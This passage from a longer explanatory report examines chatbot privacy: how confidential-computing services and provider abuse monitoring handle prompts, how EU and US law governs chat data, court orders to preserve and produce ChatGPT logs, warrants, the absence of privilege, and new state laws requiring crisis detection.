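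Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. If a classifier inside a sealed server leads to a ban, nobody at the company can open the conversation to check the decision, so the user has to supply the evidence. Abuse also changes quickly, so a provider has to update its classifiers often. Each update changes the hash, and outsiders have to inspect the new version before they can trust it.

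Detecting patterns across requests is harder still in the systems from Apple, Meta and Google. All three route requests through relays that hide the user's internet address, and they avoid linking requests to an identity. This prevents a rogue employee from picking out one person's requests and sending them to a tampered server. But the server also can't link requests from the same person, so it can't combine evidence of abuse across them.

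### Lumo and Confer

Some smaller companies sell chatbots mainly on privacy. Proton, the Swiss company behind the encrypted email service Proton Mail, launched one called Lumo in July 2025. The app encrypts each prompt so that only Lumo's servers can decrypt it. The servers then process the prompt as readable text, as other hosted chatbots' servers do, but Proton promises not to log it. Lumo stores saved chats encrypted, and only the user's devices can decrypt them.

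Police or hackers who obtained Proton's stored data couldn't read the chats in it. But Proton's own servers can read a prompt while the model is answering it. Proton could screen the prompt then, and users have to trust that it doesn't also save a copy.

Confer, introduced around the turn of 2026 by Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, goes further by running the model inside a trusted execution environment. If the hardware works as intended, the operator can't read a prompt even during processing. Confer publishes its software, and the user's device checks the server's attestation before sending anything. Users keep the keys to their saved chats.

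The table compares these services with the two business systems. The screening column shows what each design makes possible, whether or not the company does it.

| Service | Software that can read a prompt during processing | Screening the design allows | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Sealed software in a public log | Single requests, inside the server | Published software and attestation |
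| Meta Private Processing | Sealed software on an outside list | Single requests, inside the server | The listed hashes and attestation |
| Google Private AI Compute | Sealed software | Single requests, inside the server | Attestation and NCC Group's review |
| Lumo | Proton's ordinary servers | Single requests, but not saved chats | The app's code, but not what the servers log |
| Confer | Sealed software | Single requests, inside the server | Published software and attestation |
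| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's automated systems | Patterns across requests | Records in the customer's own storage |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Automated systems of Anthropic or its cloud partner | Patterns across requests | Records and access logs in the customer's own cloud |

A single request can include a long conversation, because chatbot apps usually send the earlier messages with each new one. A classifier in Confer or Lumo could therefore detect an attack that develops within one chat, but it would miss an attack spread over several chats, as in the two conversations in Houze's example.

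No service in the table has both the strongest privacy and the broadest monitoring. In principle, a company could offer both by analyzing activity across requests inside sealed hardware that customers can check. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions such hardware.

### How far "staff cannot read it" goes

OpenAI and Anthropic promise that their employees can't see the text, but they don't promise that their systems can't process it, a difference DeepLearning.AI stresses in its comparison. To look for patterns, software written by the provider has to decrypt and process the conversations, wherever the customer stores them.

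An employee who couldn't open conversations directly might still be able to change the program that opens them. For example, a modified version could copy text into an error report, deliberately or by mistake. Companies normally guard against this by requiring a second person to approve changes to important code. Customers depend on the provider's internal controls unless published software and attestation allow them to detect such a change themselves. As of early September 2026, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

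Even a signal without content can reveal something about a customer. If OpenAI's staff see that a pharmaceutical company has triggered a severe alert about biology, they learn something about its research. By early September, neither company had disclosed exactly which behaviour counts as a cyberattack or as unsafe, so customers couldn't predict what would trigger an alert.

The provider can also change the terms without changing any code. Under the June rule, some businesses had to make an exception to the zero data retention they had already agreed with Anthropic, or go without its best models. Anthropic may change or withdraw its temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse. OpenAI can move a customer to Private Retention or, if it suspects severe risks, to Safety Retention, under which people may read flagged text. It must give written notice first, so a customer that objects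 can stop sending prompts.

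## What the law allows, requires and forbids

A large company can negotiate its terms with a chatbot provider, but consumers have to rely on the published terms and whatever protection the law adds. European law requires a company to have a legal basis for any use of personal data. American federal law mostly regulates interception and disclosure, so a provider can do a great deal with the chats it receives if it keeps its promises and doesn't share them with others.

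### Two chats under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person, which includes nearly every chat linked to an account. Suppose a man in Lyon has two conversations on a personal ChatGPT account. In one, he writes that he has stopped taking his medication for bipolar disorder and wants to hurt his brother, and a classifier flags the chat. In the other, he asks for help with an email to his employer about his diabetes, and OpenAI selects that chat for training.

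The GDPR calls the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data the controller. A processor handles the data for the controller, on the controller's instructions. OpenAI is the controller for both of the man's chats. A firm that supplies contractors to rate the diabetes email would normally be a processor, and OpenAI would remain responsible for what the firm does with the text. Christakis found that all five providers in the study promise in some form not to sell users' data, but disclose too little about which vendors can see it. If the man used his employer's ChatGPT account instead, the employer would normally be the controller and OpenAI its processor.

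A controller needs one of six legal bases, which include consent, a legal obligation and "legitimate interests". Chatbot providers usually rely on legitimate interests for both monitoring and training. To use that basis, the company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's own interests must not outweigh it. For the flagged chat, OpenAI can point to the brother's safety, and it couldn't detect the threat without processing the message. The case for training is weaker. Improving its answers is also a lawful interest, but OpenAI could train on other people's emails instead, and the man may not expect a stranger to read about his diabetes.

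When a company relies on legitimate interests, people can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Preventing violence is a much more compelling reason than improving the emails a chatbot writes, which helps explain why providers can offer an opt-out from training but not from abuse monitoring. A company that relies on consent needs users to make a clear, active choice. A switch that is already on, like the one Anthropic showed existing users in 2025, would be weak evidence of consent in Europe.

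Under the rule of purpose limitation, a company must collect data for specific purposes and can't reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are related, what the person would expect, how sensitive the data is, and how the reuse could affect them. Screening the man's threat is closely related to running the chatbot safely. Training a classifier on it is less closely related, and using it to choose his advertisements would be very hard to justify. For the diabetes email, much depends on how precisely OpenAI described the training. In a 2013 opinion, Europe's data protection authorities said purposes such as "improving users' experience" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail, and many chatbot policies use similar phrases.

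Both chats also contain health data, a special category that the GDPR generally prohibits companies from using unless an exception applies. Explicit consent would cover the diabetes email, but leaving a training switch on doesn't count as explicit consent. An exception that might cover the flagged chat lets a company use health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person the data is about can't consent. Another exception, for substantial public interest, requires a specific law. Neither of these two exceptions clearly fits the routine screening of millions of chats.

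A chat can fall under the EU's prohibition on processing sensitive data even if most of it is ordinary text. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. Applied strictly, this rule would make any general chatbot difficult to run. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI training sets despite a company's efforts to remove it.

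The man also has a right to know what will happen to his messages. When OpenAI collects them, it must tell him its purposes and legal bases, who will receive them (or what kinds of recipients), and how long it will keep them. A general notice is enough, so OpenAI doesn't have to alert him each time a reviewer opens a chat, but he can ask afterwards. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer was entitled to know when and why the bank's staff had consulted his data, though not normally which employees. By the same reasoning, the man could ask OpenAI when its staff read his flagged chat. He would be less likely to get an answer about the diabetes email if OpenAI had already disconnected it from his account.

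### Regulators and the *EDPS v SRB* ruling

Italy's data protection authority has been the most active European regulator of chatbots. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, of which €9 million was for processing data without an adequate legal basis, according to Constantin. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision is one regulator's interpretation of the GDPR and doesn't settle the law. In 2025 the authority fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because it had not identified a legal basis. The authority also ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the companies behind the chatbot claimed that European law didn't apply to them.

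The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing and running a model, but only if the company passes the three-part test for the particular use. Part of that test is whether people could reasonably expect the use. The Board also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Christakis notes that the Board has warned that telling users not to enter sensitive details risks shifting the company's responsibility onto them.

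In reporting on Project Lily, OpenAI's programme for having contractors rate ChatGPT conversations, Constantin pointed to a Court of Justice of the European Union ruling that arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. After the rescue of Banco Popular Español in June 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB collected comments from the people affected, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which could not look up who had written them.

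The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, decided that the SRB should have told people about Deloitte. A lower EU court annulled that decision. On 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment.

The Court of Justice found three errors in the lower court's ruling, according to the criminal-law journal eucrim. The lower court should have treated the comments as personal data because opinions are closely linked to the people who hold them. It should also have recognised that coded comments can remain personal data for the SRB even if Deloitte can't identify anyone. And it should have assessed the duty to inform from the SRB's position at the time the SRB collected the comments. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the lower court to decide the remaining issues.

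The court did, however, reject the Supervisor's argument that coded data is always personal data for everyone as long as the controller keeps the key, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling*. A contractor who can't identify a writer may therefore have fewer duties than the company that supplied the text.

The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* argues that the ruling also applies to the GDPR because the two laws are so similar. If so, OpenAI must still disclose that it sends chats to contractors, even if it removes the man's username from the diabetes email. OpenAI could reply that the GDPR lets it name categories of recipients instead of individual ones, and that its help page mentions service providers who label data. A regulator would then have to decide whether a help page is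 clear and prominent enough.

### When the provider is the other party

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, and some states, including California, let residents see and delete their data, with exceptions. Federal health privacy rules bind hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so they usually don't cover what a patient types into a consumer chatbot. State consumer protection laws provide some of the missing protection. Eight states used them to sue OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

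The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting other people's communications. It doesn't normally apply to someone who takes part in the conversation or has the consent of one participant. A person who types a question into Claude is sending it to Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic can argue that it is a party to the conversation and hasn't intercepted anything. The exception doesn't cover a party that intercepts a message in order to commit a crime or another legal wrong.

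The argument is harder to make when a chatbot works for another business. California requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation, and a shop's customer may think they are talking only to the shop. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called Verizon and other companies sued Google, whose AI had processed the calls. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case because Google allegedly could use the calls to improve its own models, which was enough to treat it as an outsider at that stage. Other judges in California have treated similar suppliers as tools of the business, like a tape recorder. A contract that bars the AI company from training on the shop's chats could therefore protect customers' privacy and also protect the AI company from wiretap claims.

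Companies also argue that users consented by accepting the terms of service. Courts examine whether those terms described the disputed practice. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), a case about the Chrome browser, a federal appeals court held that judges must ask what a reasonable user would have understood from the disclosures. Google's general privacy policy didn't automatically establish consent, because a separate notice for Chrome could have led users to expect more privacy. Chatbot companies face a similar problem if their help page mentions review by contractors but the chat window suggests a private conversation.

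The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider open the messages it has stored, but restricts it from giving their contents to others. Congress passed the act in 1986 with services such as email in mind, which carry messages between people, whereas a chatbot user writes to the provider itself.

The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act still applies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated visits to websites as electronic communications, even though there is only a computer at the other end, and search queries and text entered in online forms as "contents". By analogy, prompts and the model's answers should both count. One difficulty with this view is that the act allows disclosure with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient, so a chatbot company that counts as the recipient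 could claim the right to consent on its own behalf.

The act's emergency exception matters most in cases of threatened violence. A provider may give content to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the emergency requires immediate disclosure. The act would therefore have allowed, but not required, OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge user if the company had believed there was such an emergency. Christakis points out that companies are applying a decades-old exception to much more intimate material.

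### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the national clearing house, as soon as reasonably possible once they actually know of it. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. It also requires providers to preserve the reported material for a year. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly fails to report.

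The same statute, section 2258A of the federal criminal code, specifies that providers don't have to monitor their users or search for this material. OpenAI and Anthropic choose to scan uploads for it. If a scan finds an apparent case, the provider must report it, which is why OpenAI keeps flagged images even under zero data retention.

A legal duty to search could make prosecutions harder. The Fourth Amendment of the US Constitution restricts government searches, and a company that the government compels to search may count as a government agent. Defendants could then argue that the company needed a warrant. Human review can also affect whether police need a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed one to open images that Google's software had matched with known abuse material, because no Google employee had viewed them first. Some other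 appeals courts disagree.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can require a provider to keep conversations that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request for OpenAI to preserve all the logs. But she asked the company whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected, citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

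When the news organisations asked again, Wang found that OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would save this data without an order. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, so paying for an account didn't necessarily protect a user. It also covered API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API traffic under ZDR. According to OpenAI, Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded.

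OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, but she declined within days. She thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also refused to change the order. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Some probably did, but the order made no exception for people who had deleted a conversation about a divorce or an illness.

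The two sides later agreed to end the continuing duty, and Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with dozens of listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the requests came from.

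Suppose a ChatGPT Plus user in Ohio deleted a chat on 1 June 2025. OpenAI's normal policy was to erase it by about 1 July, but because of the order, it would still have the chat after the duty ended. If the user had written it in Paris, OpenAI could have erased it after the October agreement. OpenAI said on 22 October 2025 that the remaining data came from April to September. April is probably included because OpenAI hadn't yet erased that month's chats when the order arrived.

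OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open this data, and only to meet legal obligations. At the time of the update, OpenAI had not given the data to the news organisations. The order overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats from users who had opted out of training, but it didn't allow OpenAI to train on those chats.

### The 20 million chats

The news organisations also wanted to read conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI had tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The two sides eventually focused on a sample of 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024, and excluded Enterprise, Edu, Business and API customers.

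This sample is separate from the deleted chats that OpenAI had to preserve in 2025. Wang's order of 7 November 2025 describes the sample as "retained" logs, so chats from 2023 that users deleted before OpenAI drew the sample may well not be in it.

Someone who used ChatGPT often could easily have a conversation in the sample. The total number of conversations OpenAI drew from isn't public, but if it were 20 billion, for example, each would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being among the 20 million selected. A user with 500 conversations would then have had about a 39 per cent chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of having at least one in the sample.

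OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations relevant to the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this because chats that didn't reproduce any articles could still help test OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. For example, if ChatGPT rarely reproduced news, OpenAI might use that in its favour, and nobody could calculate the rate from the infringing chats alone. This is a good reason to look at a random sample, but it doesn't show that the sample had to be so large.

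On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld Wang's orders. OpenAI had compared the chats to wiretapped phone calls, but Stein considered users' privacy interest weaker because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to the company. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* lists the safeguards he found sufficient. The parties had reduced the sample from billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a protective order limited who could see the text. He also found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least burdensome option.

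Stein's comparison is accurate in one respect, since nobody secretly recorded the users. But most of them knew only that they were sending text to OpenAI and couldn't have expected to share it with a newspaper's lawyers. De-identification is also imperfect, as tests of OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million anonymous conversations, bringing the total to 108 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the additional conversations as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter that blocks ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore show how often the model copied text without the filter.

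The news organisations have since asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November 2026, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

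### Search warrants

Police and prosecutors can demand chats too. OpenAI's policy is to give American law enforcement users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. To get a warrant, investigators normally have to show a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. xAI's policy is less protective, because it also mentions subpoenas and court orders, which can be easier to get.

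Pfefferkorn describes a warrant that a Homeland Security agent in Maine obtained for ChatGPT data. The agent didn't know the suspect's name but knew about a particular prompt and answer, which OpenAI could use to find the account. The agent cited the Stored Communications Act in the application, which suggests that at least this agent believed the act covered OpenAI. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. In another case, the FBI already knew the suspect's identity and used a warrant to obtain the person's Grok prompts from xAI.

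If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list everyone who typed something similar. Lawyers call a demand for such a list a reverse prompt warrant. For instance, investigators in a poisoning case could request every account used to ask about a certain toxin, which would include those of novelists, students and worried parents. OpenAI's policy requires demands to identify the account unambiguously, so the company would have grounds to refuse.

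Something similar has already happened with location data. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, which cover data from every phone in a certain area, these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. In March 2026 the Supreme Court was about to hear *Chatrie*, a case about geofence warrants, but Pfefferkorn doubted that any ruling would settle the question for chatbots.

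Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve an account while they apply for a warrant. Under the Stored Communications Act, the provider must then keep what it has for 90 days, and investigators can renew the request for another 90. Christakis warns that such requests can preserve temporary chats and chats that the user has deleted. The requests can't recover text that the provider has already erased.

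The act may protect users better in civil cases. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* explains that the act probably prevents someone from subpoenaing OpenAI for the content of a user's chats. A divorcing husband who wants his wife's chats, for example, would instead have to ask the court to make her hand over her own copies. In the copyright case, however, OpenAI was the defendant and had to produce its own records.

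### No doctor or lawyer in the chat

Patients can usually stop a doctor or therapist from revealing what they discussed in confidence, and clients can do the same with a lawyer, though the details vary by state and there are exceptions. No American court or legislature has created an equivalent for conversations with a chatbot, which Christakis describes as ordinary records in law. TechSpot cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. Some of the conversations belonged to the people suing. In *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, Waldvogel and De Vynck describe one such case, in which a teenager identified as R.K.C. sued several social media companies over his mental health and his ChatGPT conversations became public.

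In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that legal privilege did not protect reports a defendant had prepared with Claude. The defendant had used the chatbot before his arrest in November 2025 to write about his possible defence and the charges he expected. His lawyers identified about 31 such documents and claimed privilege over them. Rakoff called this a "question of first impression nationwide", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Think Before You Chat* (2026). He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer. He also noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' prompts and disclose them to others, which weighed against the claim.

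The law also protects some material that people prepare for a lawsuit, known as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month as *Heppner*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself reveal her use of ChatGPT to prepare her case. The judge regarded the chatbot as a tool, so using it didn't count as disclosing her work to an opponent. Rakoff had denied work-product protection too, partly because Heppner prepared the reports without being asked to by his lawyers. The two cases differ in their facts, but people who use a consumer chatbot to prepare for court can't yet rely on either kind of protection.

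The arguments for a chatbot privilege resemble those for therapist-patient privilege. People may not seek help if they fear exposure, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may have nowhere else to ask. But doctors and lawyers have professional duties and can lose their licences, while a chatbot company owes its users no comparable duty. A broad privilege could also hide evidence of a planned crime from the victim's family. Even therapists' confidentiality has limits. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

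### Laws on detecting and reporting danger

Legislators have started to require chatbot companies to detect users in crisis, mostly those at risk of suicide. By 1 September 2026, 12 American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Companion chatbots usually have human-like features and hold continuing conversations, though the definitions differ by state. Common requirements include crisis protocols, protections for minors and notices that the user is talking to an AI.

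| Law or bill | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| New York, first companion law | In force | Detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| California, SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm |
| Hawaii, companion law | In force by September 2026 | Similar subjects, with its own definitions |
| Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | Passed, take effect in 2027 | Similar subjects, with differences by state |
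| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed 10 September 2026 | Determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor |
| New York, second companion law | Signed 28 October 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | No "unsafe" companion features for under-18s |
| California, PAUSE Act | Bill in April 2026 | Detect intent to harm oneself or others, with a policy on notifying contacts or authorities |
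| Canada, Bill C-34 | In committee in early December 2026 | Crisis measures, disclosure of any procedure for reporting to police |

SB 243 effectively requires monitoring, because a company can't respond to signs that a user is suicidal without software that looks for them. It doesn't require an employee to read the chat or call anyone. The company can meet much of the duty by having the chatbot automatically show a crisis line's number.

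California's newer law, SB 1119, may lead companies to collect more data. An operator must find out how old its users are or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), so a company that wants to offer adults fewer restrictions will need evidence of their age. According to Levy, legislation signed in September also requires companies to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits. The assessments and audits could give outsiders some of the information about safety systems that companies have kept private so far.

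The PAUSE Act would go furthest towards reporting. The California State Assembly's analysis defines a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others, so the bill would also cover threats of violence. The chatbot would warn the user after the first such statement. Operators would also need a policy on pausing conversations, suspending accounts, and notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities", according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). From 2028, they would report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying users.

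Canada's Bill C-34 would impose a general duty to act "responsibly" but wouldn't oblige companies to call the police (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). After new reports about Tumbler Ridge in September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant this bill or another (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

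The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a reporting duty that might apply to chatbot providers. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The same act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Its definition of hosting covers services that store information for their users, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a private chatbot conversation fits. If it does, OpenAI might have to report the threat that the man in Lyon made against his brother.

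In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, the law professor Lior writes that disputes over whether chatbots are products, services or media complicate legal claims against the companies in the United States. Lior proposes a narrow duty to warn that would apply only after software has flagged a user and people have reviewed the case, starting with the most serious and credible threats. This would avoid automatic police reports based on a classifier's score. It could also give companies a reason to review fewer chats, since the duty would begin only when a person had read one. A legislature could prevent that by requiring companies to review certain flags, but that would require them to read more private conversations.
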